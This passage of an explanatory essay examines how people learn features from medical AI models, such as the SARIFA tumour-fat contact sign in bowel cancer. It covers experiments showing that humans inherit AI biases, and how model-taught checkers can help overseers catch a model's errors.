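Even a rough description helps researchers decide which of a network's features to pursue. Ten of the 200 groups explained about 60% of the variation in scores, and the pathologists described one of those ten as out-of-focus regions. These regions were associated with lower predicted risk, but researchers would have little reason to look for a biological explanation, because blur comes from how the image was made.

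Sometimes researchers can't find a description at all. Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, trained a network on slides from the same archive to predict whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. An early version gave higher predictions for slides scanned after a certain date. Most slides from patients without spread were scanned first, and the network had learned some difference between the earlier and later scans. The team inspected the slides and the scanning records but never found out what had changed, so they dropped the older slides. The corrected version relied partly on a pattern of fat, inflammatory cells and occasional tumour cells.

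### Five people learn the feature

Wulczyn and colleagues next tested whether people could recognise the tumour-adipose feature. The five learners were all authors of the paper, and two were anatomic pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue. They first studied 50 example patches. Half were prototypes from the centre of the group, and half were chosen at random from the group to show how much its members varied. The learners then judged 50 practice patches, with the sorting program's labels as feedback. The final test had 200 new patches, half of them from the group.

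The pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%, and the other three scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. As in the retinal study, medical experience gave no visible advantage. The answer key was the sorting program's grouping, so these scores measure agreement with the program, not ability to predict survival.

The two pathologists seem to have learned something slightly different from what the program was doing. Their scores mean that they disagreed with the program on 26 and 19 patches. But they agreed with each other on 93.5% of patches and differed on only 13, so there were 16 patches where both disagreed with the program. If their errors had been independent, we would expect only two or three such patches. Some of the 16 may have been misleading pictures. But the pathologists may also have settled on a narrower idea, "cancer cells near fat", and applied it more consistently than the program, which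 grouped patches by their general appearance.

### Scoring new patients by eye

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) asked two pathologists to score 258 colon cancers for the feature. The cancers came from a hospital in Monza, near Milan, and the pathologists had 8 and 12 years of experience with such tissue. To prepare, they studied and discussed the published patches, viewed the feature at different magnifications, and practised on cases from their own archive. They then examined every tumour slide through an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes.

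They had learned from the patches to recognise the feature, but not to score a whole tumour, so they devised four grades: absent (138 tumours), in one place (26), in several places (31) and widespread (63). Working separately, they gave the same grade to 72% of tumours. They agreed on 90% when judging only whether the feature was widespread, a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues point out that pathologists often agree less on signs they already use. For cancer cells inside small vessels, for example, studies using the standard stain have reported kappas of 0.23 to 0.28.

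The pathologists settled their disagreements together before anyone compared the grades with survival. In the main planned comparison, patients with the feature in several places or more died from any cause at 1.55 times the rate of the comparison group, after allowing for stage (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). This ratio of death rates is called a hazard ratio. Only 36 patients had died of the cancer itself, and the hazard ratio for those deaths was 1.86, which was not statistically significant (95% interval 0.95 to 3.62).

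Nearly all the added risk was in the widespread group. Compared with patients without the feature, patients in this group had a hazard ratio of 1.87 for death from any cause (1.23 to 2.85) and 2.29 for death from the cancer (1.09 to 4.70). Patients with the feature in one or several places did about as well as those without it.

The results are good evidence that people can learn a feature from a network's examples and use it to predict an important outcome, in a different country and with different equipment. But they come from one hospital, and the hazard ratios are based on the joint judgments of two pathologists who had trained together. Google, whose researchers had discovered the feature, partly funded the study and helped design it and analyse the data.

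### A definition in words

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile introduced a feature based on what they had seen in tumours rather than on a neural network. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) described it in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*. When a bowel cancer spreads outwards, the surrounding tissue usually reacts with inflammation or a scar-like growth, which separates the cancer from the fat beyond. In some tumours this barrier is missing in places. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one place along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells.

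This is articulation in the sense used so far, because a pathologist elsewhere can apply the criterion without seeing the Augsburg group's slides, though she still needs a trained eye to recognise a tumour gland or a fat cell. When two reviewers later used the criterion, they could say what they disagreed about, which was mostly whether a thin rim of tissue lay between the tumour cells and the fat.

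Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. The team included SARIFA's developers and several of the people who had worked on the tumour-adipose feature. They checked which of the patches published by Wulczyn and colleagues met the SARIFA definition.

| Patches published by Wulczyn and colleagues | Met the SARIFA definition |
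|---|---|
| Prototypes of the learned feature | 25 of 25 |
| Random examples of the learned feature | 16 of 25 |
| Practice patches with the learned feature | 13 of 25 |
| Test patches with the learned feature | 63 of 100 |
| All patches with the learned feature | 117 of 175 (66.9%) |
| Patches without the learned feature | 0 of 125 |

All of the prototypes showed direct contact between the cancer and the fat, so this may have been close to what the group had in common. Among the remaining third of the patches, many had scar-like or inflamed tissue between the cancer and the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat. Others had no cancer next to the fat, just inflammatory cells or small knots of nerve tissue that resemble cancer. A pathologist who had learned the feature from these examples might have sensed that some were odd, but with the definition, the reviewers could say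 exactly how each one differed.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patches without the feature came at random from all over the tumours, and many probably contained no fat. Still, by the 3/n formula, direct contact probably occurs in no more than about 2.4% of the patches that the program left out.

### Splitting the learned category

With the definition, researchers could test which part of the learned category predicted survival. Patients whose cancer lies near fat without touching it should also die sooner if closeness is enough, but should do about as well as everyone else if direct contact is necessary.

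Reitsam and colleagues tested this on bowel cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour slides and genetic data. Of 207 tumours, 69 were SARIFA-positive, and 45 of the other 138 had the tumour-adipose feature. The patients with those 45 tumours did not die significantly sooner than the remaining 93 patients, and the researchers suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the difference in survival.

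This conclusion is plausible, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. *Novel biomarker SARIFA in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Grozdanov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same 207 tumours, reports a median follow-up of only 26 months and a hazard ratio of 4.58 (interval 1.82 to 11.50) for the effect of SARIFA on death from the cancer. An interval that wide implies only about 20 cancer deaths in the whole collection, perhaps six or seven of them among the 138 SARIFA-negative patients. A similar calculation gives about 23 deaths from any cause in that group.

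With so few deaths, the hazard ratio for the 45 patients would have had to reach about 2.4 to be statistically significant. No hazard ratio for death from any cause in the Monza study was that high. Patients with the feature tended to die earlier, with a p-value of 0.22 for the difference in overall survival. Working back from that p-value gives a hazard ratio of roughly 1.7, with an interval from about 0.7 to 4. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one the Monza pathologists found for widespread disease. A study with the same proportions would need about 220 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5.

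The reviewers also had no fixed limit on how far from the fat a cancer could be, so another team might have chosen a different 45. Defining direct contact made it possible to ask the question, but the half of the comparison that still relied on a learned impression remained vague.

The two scoring systems also imply different risks for patients with a single spot. Under the SARIFA rule, one point of contact makes a tumour positive, which suggests that a single spot carries some risk. In Monza, patients with the feature in one place had slightly better survival than those with none (hazard ratio 0.91), but there were only 26 of them, and the interval ran from 0.46 to 1.78. A larger study that counted the points of direct contact could show whether a single spot raises risk.

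### The link to fat metabolism

A definition that mentions fat cells also suggests where to look for a cause. Tumours need energy and building material, and fat cells store both. If cancer cells take up fat from the cells they touch, the genes involved in fat uptake should be more active in SARIFA-positive tumours. In earlier work on stomach cancer, the Augsburg group had found that tumour cells at the advancing edge contained high levels of FABP4 and CD36, two proteins that help cells take up and transport fatty acids.

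Reitsam, Grozdanov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 196 of the bowel cancers. They found no characteristic mutations in the SARIFA-positive tumours, but 27 genes, including FABP4 and CD36, differed in activity by more than one and a half times. In the later comparison with the learned feature, the researchers divided tumours into those touching fat, those only near it, and those neither touching nor near it. Both genes tended to be more active the closer the tumours were to fat, but the differences between the middle group and each of the other two were not statistically significant. A wider search found 60 genes that were more active in tumours touching fat than in those only near it, including FABP4, CD36 and several others involved in fat metabolism.

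A simpler explanation for some of this is that some samples contained more fat than others. The measurements came from whole pieces of tissue, which contain other cells besides cancer cells. One of the 60 genes, ADIPOQ, carries the instructions for a hormone that fat cells make. A sample with more fat would show more activity in such genes even if the cancer cells had not changed. The stomach cancer results help to answer this objection, because the researchers looked at the tumour cells at the edge. Separating the cell types in bowel cancer would be a better test.

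The evidence for the learned feature is weaker still. The FABP4 and CD36 genes were also more active in tumours classed as having the feature, but the researchers had put every SARIFA-positive tumour in that class without checking for it. SARIFA-positive tumours made up 69 of the 114 in the class, so they could account for the whole association.

Even with these doubts, the proposed mechanism gives researchers an experiment to try. Other scientists have reported that blocking FABP4 shrinks ovarian tumours in preclinical experiments, and researchers could test this in bowel cancers that touch fat. The survival statistics alone would not have suggested it.

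### What other groups found

By 2026, enough groups had applied the SARIFA definition for researchers to combine their results. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled eight sets of patients from six studies. Pathologists agreed closely (kappa 0.77 to 0.917), and the hazard ratios varied little between sets.

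| Comparison | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature in several places or more, against less (L'Imperio and colleagues) | 258 | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Learned feature widespread, against none (L'Imperio and colleagues) | 201 of the 258 | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |
| SARIFA-positive, against negative (pooled by Reitsam and colleagues) | 4,545 and 5,932 | 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68) | 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) |

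The estimates for the two features are similar in size, but those for SARIFA are far more precise because it has been tested more, not because it predicts better. It has had more tests in part because any pathologist with old slides and survival records could run one.

All the pooled studies looked back at existing records, and two of the four people who combined them had helped develop SARIFA. Lao, Tian and Guan (2026), an outside group in China, reached much the same result in *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*, with a hazard ratio of 1.48 (1.37 to 1.61) for death from any cause in bowel cancer. They rate the certainty of their evidence on overall survival as moderate. But their analysis draws on many of the same studies, so it checks the pooling rather than adding new evidence about patients.

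Lao and colleagues also show that the claim can be tested in cancers other than the one for which pathologists first made it. In stomach cancer the hazard ratio was 1.65 (1.44 to 1.89). In the only study of prostate cancer it was 1.29 (0.76 to 2.20), so the feature may not predict survival in that cancer. The pancreatic and prostate studies also changed the feature's definition somewhat, but readers can allow for this because both versions are written down.

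Researchers disagree about whether doctors should start using the feature. Foersch, Harb and colleagues want pathologists to include SARIFA in their reports. Their 2025 paper, *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, covers tumours that had grown deep into or through the bowel wall. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues think that studies following new patients should come first. Waiting for those studies seems safer if the SARIFA result would change anyone's treatment. In one large study, chemotherapy helped SARIFA-positive patients more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

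### Is skill a kind of understanding?

Two philosophers of science give reasons to treat the trained eye as more than a temporary substitute for a description in words.

Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that skill is part of understanding itself. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and a theory is intelligible only to people with the skill to use it. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. A physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure. A student who has memorised the equations but can't do this doesn't yet understand gases.

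This fits pathology well, since the SARIFA definition is useless to someone who can't recognise a fat cell. But the skill de Regt means is skill in using a theory. A pathologist who believes that tumours feed on the fat they touch would expect, for instance, that a layer of scar tissue protects the patient and that a drug that blocks the uptake of fat helps. A pathologist who has only learned to recognise the network's patches has no such expectations, however accurate she is. On de Regt's account, she has a skill that understanding may need, but she does not yet understand why these patients die sooner.

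Peter Lipton defends a more generous view in his essay *Understanding without Explanation* (2009). He identifies understanding with the kinds of knowledge that explanations provide, such as knowledge of causes or of how different cases fit together, and argues that people can sometimes gain this knowledge in other ways. In his best-known example, someone who watches a moving model of the solar system may come to see why Mars seems to reverse its path across the sky, yet be unable to put the explanation into words. Lipton thinks this person still understands why Mars appears to move that way.

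If he is right, a wordless skill can amount to understanding, so we have to ask what the learners have learned. The model of the solar system shows the cause, because the viewer can watch the Earth overtake Mars. A patch of tumour shows how some cells were arranged when the surgeon removed them. It does not show whether the fat fed the cancer, whether the cancer was already aggressive when it reached the fat, or whether something else caused both. The learners may have gained the other benefit, a sense that different-looking patches belong together. But a third of those patches turned out not to show direct contact, so that sense may have been partly mistaken.

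Lipton's argument works better for learners who can intervene and watch what happens. Go professionals who changed a move and saw the program's evaluation fall were learning how the evaluation depended on the move. The people who studied the tumour patches couldn't move the fat away and see whether the patient lived longer.

### Where the eye was enough

Scientists can use a reliable skill as an instrument, even if nobody can say how the skill works. A geneticist could look for genes that differ between males and females using labels from a chick sexer who can't describe the bead. Similarly, the pathologists in Monza needed only examples, a loose description and their own four grades to show that the feature predicted survival in new patients.

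Researchers could also test whether tumour depth, a known risk factor, explained the learned feature's link to survival. Most of the fat near the bowel lies outside its muscle layer, so a cancer that has reached fat has often grown deep, and doctors already know that deep tumours are more dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours of one depth category, a test that required a reliable count of the feature but not a definition of it. They found that the amount of the feature still predicted survival.

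A public criterion can also be a calculation instead of words. The sorting program assigns every patch to a group by a fixed calculation, and anyone with the program can repeat it exactly. In that respect it is more consistent than pathologists, who may disagree about a thin rim of tissue. But the calculation compares a patch's overall appearance with its group's average and doesn't separate contact from closeness, or cancer cells from nerve tissue, so repeating it doesn't show researchers which part of the measurement to change.

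Researchers needed to put the feature into words before they could divide the category and ask what each part did, or connect the feature with what biologists already knew about fat. The definition also made it easy for groups in several countries to test the same claim. By contrast, the learned feature has been tested by eye in new patients only once, apart from work by the team that compared it with SARIFA.

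The history doesn't show that the learned skill led to the description in words. The Augsburg pathologists had found their feature without the network, so bowel cancer research might have reached the same point if nobody had trained one. The network supported their finding by a different route. The two routes partly overlapped, since both relied on stained slides and survival records, but the network's result didn't start from a pathologist's hunch about fat.

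Much of what such networks use still has no name. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of a different survival network. SARIFA-positive tumours had more than eight times the odds of a high-risk label. But in the 349 cancers with complete data, SARIFA, tumour depth and spread to the lymph nodes together explained only 29.6% of the variation in the scores. Other known signs, such as small groups of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge, probably account for some of the rest.

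Doctors may still be able to use the unexplained part for prediction. The review *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting* describes a network that outperformed standard risk factors, although the biological basis of its predictions was unknown. A pathologist who learned to see what that network relies on could perhaps match some of its predictions, but someone would have to identify what she was seeing before a biologist could design an experiment to test why it matters.

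## Do people who learn from a model learn its mistakes?

Of the 25 practice patches that showed learners the tumour-adipose feature, 12 had no direct contact between cancer and fat. Whether the program mislabelled those 12 depends on what the feature is for, but the learners had no way to tell them from the other 13.

A label doesn't show whether it is right, so a learner who trusts the labels will treat a wrong one as information about the category. A conscientious learner may absorb the error better than a careless one. Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a learner judges each type of case by the majority of five examples she remembers. If the model mislabels a random 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time, and she will end up more accurate than the model. If the model instead mislabels every case of one type, all five examples of that type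 will be wrong, and she will learn the mistake.

People catch some bad lessons by comparing them with other things they know, as a doctor would if she read that asthma protects pneumonia patients. A learner who can't state what she has learned can't make that comparison until she notices the pattern in her own judgements.

### After the adviser has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a system's errors after they lose its advice. They showed participants invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. They told half of the participants that a sample with mostly dark cells had an invented disease, and the other half that it was healthy. After a short practice test, one group judged 60 samples with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong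 for the 10 in which 40% of the cells were dark.

In the second experiment, 199 people then judged 25 samples without advice. On the 40%-dark samples, those who had used the system were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. The error also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never judged. On five such samples, people who had used the system gave the answer matching its bias 2.9 times on average, compared with 2.2 for the others.

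In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the system, in either order. Working without it, those who had used it first were wrong on 33% of the 40%-dark samples, while those who had not yet used it were wrong on 7%. Working alone first didn't protect the second group, whose error rate rose to 37% when they began receiving the system's advice.

In the second experiment, 58% of the participants who used the system said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third 80.7% did. But they may not have known that their own later answers had changed, and Vicente and Matute don't describe asking them about it.

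People also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the third experiment, the standard deviation of people's error rates was 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 if everyone had the same 33% chance of getting each of the ten samples wrong, so some people must have adopted much of the system's error and others very little.

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 86 medical students. After the advice stopped, students who had used the system were wrong on 26% of the affected samples, against 1% for the rest. Those who made the most errors tended to rate the system as more helpful and accurate, which suggests they didn't realise it had misled them. On the samples where the advice had been right, students who had used the system later made slightly fewer errors than the control group, whose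 error rate was 2%. That may be a real benefit, but the control group's 2% is only about a dozen wrong answers out of 645, and one or two confused students could have given them all.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, warned some people beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In an experiment with 198 people, those who were warned made about half as many of the system's errors when they later worked alone (14% against 28%). The results were weaker in a repeat with 243 people, where the warning made almost no difference while the advice was on screen and the later gap (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant. More than 80% of the people who used the system in the repeat noticed errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, so people can know roughly how often a system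 fails and still pick up some of its errors.

To compare these experiments, we can ask how far people moved from their own error rate towards the system's, which was 100% on the affected samples. If people are wrong on a share *U* of these samples without the system and a share *T* after using it, they have taken over

(*T* − *U*) / (1 − *U*)

of its error.

| Experiment | Wrong without the system | Wrong after using it | Share of its error taken over |
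|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 5% | 18% | 14% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 7% | 33% | 28% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 1% | 26% | 25% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 6% | 24% | 19% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, with warning | 6% | 15% | 10% |

These people had a simple rule in words and could see the cells for themselves, so they were not acquiring a tacit skill, and some may just have got out of the habit of looking carefully. Vicente and Matute think this can't be the whole explanation, because the errors in the third experiment from 2023 did not fade as people continued to work alone, and the bias spread to new samples. A learner without a rule of her own would have less protection against the model's mistakes and might pick up more of them.

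A case from real clinics is closer to tacit learning. According to Vicente and Matute, Kwong and colleagues found that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

### Consistent errors and random ones

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second each. People had to judge from this quick impression whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. It enlarged the bias because the answers were inconsistent, which left few better patterns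 to use. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", it called every group sad. A learner may therefore pick up a larger error from a model than from the people who labelled its data.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network, judging each group of faces before seeing the network's answer, so they could not simply copy it. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With it they averaged 56.3%, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

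A second task compared the effects of consistent and random errors. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right, and saw the estimates of three programs. One program was always correct, and another overestimated by about 25 points on average. The third made errors as large as the second's, but in both directions. Working with the overestimating program raised people's own estimates by about two points, and by about five in a longer follow-up. The program with random errors caused no detectable shift. With the correct program, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can pick up accuracy in the same way as bias.

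Participants in this task said the correct program had influenced them more than the one that overestimated, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects lasted.

### Teaching a camera as a symptom

Models often make consistent errors because they have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the condition in the training data but isn't part of it. The network that rated asthmatics as being at lower risk was picking up the effect of their treatment, and the one that judged slides by their scan date was picking up a change in the scans. People who learn from such a model could mistake the cue for a medical sign.

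In an invented example, a specialist hospital and a screening clinic each supply 500 photographs of the retina. Disease is present in 400 of the hospital's photographs and 50 of the clinic's. The hospital's camera leaves a faint dark rim around the picture, and a network trained on the photographs learns to use the rim to detect disease. When the network picks out prototypes of disease, nearly all of them have the rim. A teacher looks through them and tells her students that darkening at the edge of the retina is an early sign of the disease.

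A student who calls every rimmed photograph diseased will diagnose 850 of the 1,000 correctly, with an AUC of 0.85. Giving her the true diagnoses as feedback won't correct her, because the rim predicts disease in these photographs. Such feedback can reveal a shortcut only if the cases include enough exceptions to it.

An auditor could find the problem by scoring the student on each source separately. She calls all of the hospital's photographs diseased and all of the clinic's healthy, so her AUC within each source is 0.5. The auditor could also crop the rims and see whether her answers change. Or the clinic could photograph its new patients with the hospital's camera. The student would call all of them diseased, and if 10% had the disease, she would be right about 10% of the time.

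The teacher's description also lets other people object. An engineer who heard about "darkening at the edge" might recognise it as the effect of a lens. The engineer would not have that chance if the student had learned the cue from prototypes alone and could not describe it.

Researchers can look for such failures by testing on new patients before anyone acts on the results. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a baby's swollen kidney is obstructed. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions while doctors treated the babies without seeing them. Hiding the predictions mattered because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually needed surgery, and a doctor who knew the prediction might have been readier to operate. A hospital could test a model-taught learner in the same way, but a trial with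 the same cameras and the same kinds of patient would not reveal the problem with the rim.

### Can experts filter the lesson?

People who already know the subject might reject the bad parts of a lesson. The two pathologists may have done this with the tumour patches where they both disagreed with the program.

Experiments with wrong advice suggest that expertise reduces people's errors but does not prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the suggestions as they worked, so these figures show whether they accepted wrong advice, not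 whether they would have repeated the mistakes without it. *AI In Dental Education* calls learning incorrect clinical reasoning from an AI system's errors "mis-skilling" and warns that it can happen at any stage of training.

Prior beliefs can also lead people to reject good advice. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked people to choose character traits for strangers from photographs, with recommendations from a supposed AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened people's stereotyping. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, but people followed these less readily. A learner who responds to advice this way will keep errors that fit her beliefs and resist corrections that don't. The experiments measured people's choices only while they could see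 the recommendations, and the paper does not analyse whether people knew how much the advice had influenced them.

Warnings may work only when people can check the advice. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that made biased suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards its position. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. In the tissue experiments, someone who doubted the advice could look at the cells again, but there is no such check for an opinion on a social issue. A person with a tacit skill can also look again, but if she learned the skill from a model, she may repeat its mistake.

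Learning from a model can be useful even if people inherit some of its errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had practised diagnosing cancer on 15 cases with full AI help then got 87.7% of new cases right on their own, while those who had practised without it got 77.8%. Those who had practised with only highlighted nodules and an estimated probability of cancer got 82.4%. But a rise in average accuracy can hide an inherited error. Someone who misdiagnoses every case of a type that makes up 5% of the total can still score 88% by getting 93% of the rest right.

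### Training with the truth

The most obvious remedy is to tell learners the true outcomes, but researchers have rarely tried it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which gave participants outcome feedback. The medical students who inherited errors in the tissue experiment received no outcome feedback during the main task.

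The most direct test so far is an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, which *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses. They gave 289 medical students either AI advice alone, advice with a statement of the AI's confidence, or feedback after each case on whether the student and the AI had been right. The students then worked alone on 30 cases that followed a hidden diagnostic rule. Cabitza and Vicente conclude that what students learned depended on the kind of support they received. But the right answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so a student who had only become more inclined to answer "positive" would score as well as one who had learned the rule.

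Feedback may also need to include more than the right answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), 251 people learned with one of three kinds of help. On a scale that adjusts for starting level, people who received feedback with an explanation gained 0.325 between the first and last tests, compared with 0.206 for those who received an AI recommendation with an explanation and 0.189 for those who received minimal feedback. While the help was available, however, the people with AI recommendations improved most, so a trainer who judged the methods by performance during the lessons would have picked the wrong one. The study measured learning in general, not inherited errors.

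Some precautions that seem sensible are too weak to rely on. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the network's answer, and their answers still drifted towards the network's. In the tissue experiment, practising alone first did not protect people either.

A better design would use the model to choose and arrange the practice cases, and ground truth to label them. The researchers who taught people to tell men's retinas from women's did something like this, since they took the practice answers from patient records. When trainers can establish the truth for only some cases, they should check those where the model is most likely to be wrong, such as cases where an expert or a second model disagrees with it. If they instead check a random tenth and use the model's labels for the rest, then for any type of case the model always gets wrong, a learner will see about nine wrong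 labels for every correct one.

Trainers should also tell learners which cases the model got wrong, and group these cases by type. For example, a learner who sees several of these samples from the tissue experiment together could work out that the model fails when light cells slightly outnumber dark ones. Trainers would also need to say how common these cases are.

Trainers can make a shortcut useless by matching the examples. If every diseased eye in the practice set is paired with a healthy one from the same camera, a student who relies on the rim will be right only half the time and will learn from feedback that the rim doesn't help. Matching requires a record of which camera took each picture, and it doesn't address shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

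Nobody has properly tested these designs. Researchers could train two groups on the same cases, one with a model's labels and the other with correct labels, and then test both on the types of case that the model gets wrong. Both the second group's training and the test require known correct answers, which are unavailable for most chess positions. Scoring grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero instead would count a mistake they learned from it as a success.

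## Can such skill catch the model's mistakes?

People rarely copy a model perfectly, so even a learner who has picked up many of its mistakes will sometimes disagree with it. Her disagreements help an overseer only if they happen more often when the model is wrong than when it is right.

Let *e* be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, *W* the chance that a checker disagrees with a wrong answer, and *R* the chance that she disagrees with a right one. When she disagrees, the chance that the model has made an error is

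*eW* / (*eW* + (1 − *e*)*R*).

If *W* and *R* are equal, this is just *e*, and the overseer learns nothing from her objection.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 500 wrong. A checker who is right 80% of the time, independently of the model, will object to 400 of the errors. She will also object to 1,900 of the 9,500 right answers, because she gets a fifth of those questions wrong herself, so only 17% of her objections are correct. Now suppose a learner imitates the model but disagrees with it at random in 20% of cases. She will object to 100 errors and 1,900 right answers, so 5% of her objections are correct. An overseer would find about as many errors by reviewing 2,000 answers at random. An accuracy test would barely distinguish the learner from the checker, since the learner is right 77% of the time and the checker 80%.

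The independent checker is useful if someone can look up the truth in the cases she flags. They would find 400 errors in her 2,300 flagged cases, compared with about 115 in the same number of random cases. Changing the model's answer whenever she objected would fix those 400 errors but create 1,900 new ones. Her objections would be right more often than not only if she were more accurate than the model.

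Someone who learns from the model can do better than the random imitator, because people who see many examples can average out the model's occasional errors. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors are occasional ones, on types of case that the model usually gets right, and the other 300 are consistent ones, on types that it always gets wrong. A learner who has picked up the model's usual answer for each type, but departs from it by mistake in 10% of cases, will object to 180 of the occasional errors, 30 of the consistent errors and 950 right answers. She is 88% accurate, which is better than the independent checker, but she finds about half as many errors. Most of the errors she misses are consistent, so in a clinic they would harm the same kind of patient every time.

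| Checker | Objections to the 500 errors | Objections to the 9,500 right answers | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent of the model | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Imitator who disagrees at random | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Imitator who has averaged out the model's slips | 210 | 950 | 18% |
| 95% accurate, independent of the model | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Technician who flags blurred photographs | 100 | 100 | 50% |

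The technician in the last row has skill only about the model. She cannot answer any of the questions herself, and knows only that the model does badly on blurred photographs. There are 200 of these, and the model gets half of them wrong. She misses four-fifths of the model's errors, but her objections are as likely to be right as those of a person who matches the model's accuracy.

A model-taught learner might also have information that the model lacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes her medicine when the electronic records don't show it. The learner may have seen true outcomes during training, as the people who learned to tell men's retinas from women's did. She may also judge sensibly in cases where the model fails. If a thumb covers half the lens, she will know that there is nothing to diagnose, while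 a network may still give a confident answer. None of these advantages comes from the model's lessons, so an overseer who wants them should choose checkers who already have them or train checkers in other ways.

### Learning where a model fails

People don't seem to learn much about a model's failures just by using it. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes volunteers who judged whether videos showed a stalled blood vessel, with advice from an AI assistant. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know or were unsure what types of errors it made. The researchers had tuned two of the three versions of the assistant to make one kind of error more than the other. Of the 33 people who answered a question about these two versions, only nine correctly picked the more common kind, and most thought the errors were evenly split.

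People who say they don't know may still have a useful hunch, so whether they can predict the model's failures matters more than what they say they know. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes an experiment by Bos and colleagues in which people did not learn, over several trials, to predict an image classifier's performance. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary. A checker who does this will trust the model too much on tasks it does badly.

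People can learn a model's weakness when it is simple and consistent. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and players decided whether to accept each verdict. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also press a "compute" button, which earned and cost nothing. The researchers generated the correct verdicts at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

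In one version, Marvin failed on small circles and nothing else. One player first learned to reject his verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds had mostly worked out that the colour didn't matter. Players did worse when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, or when the objects had more features to keep track of. (The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably also removed some honest people who had failed to learn.)

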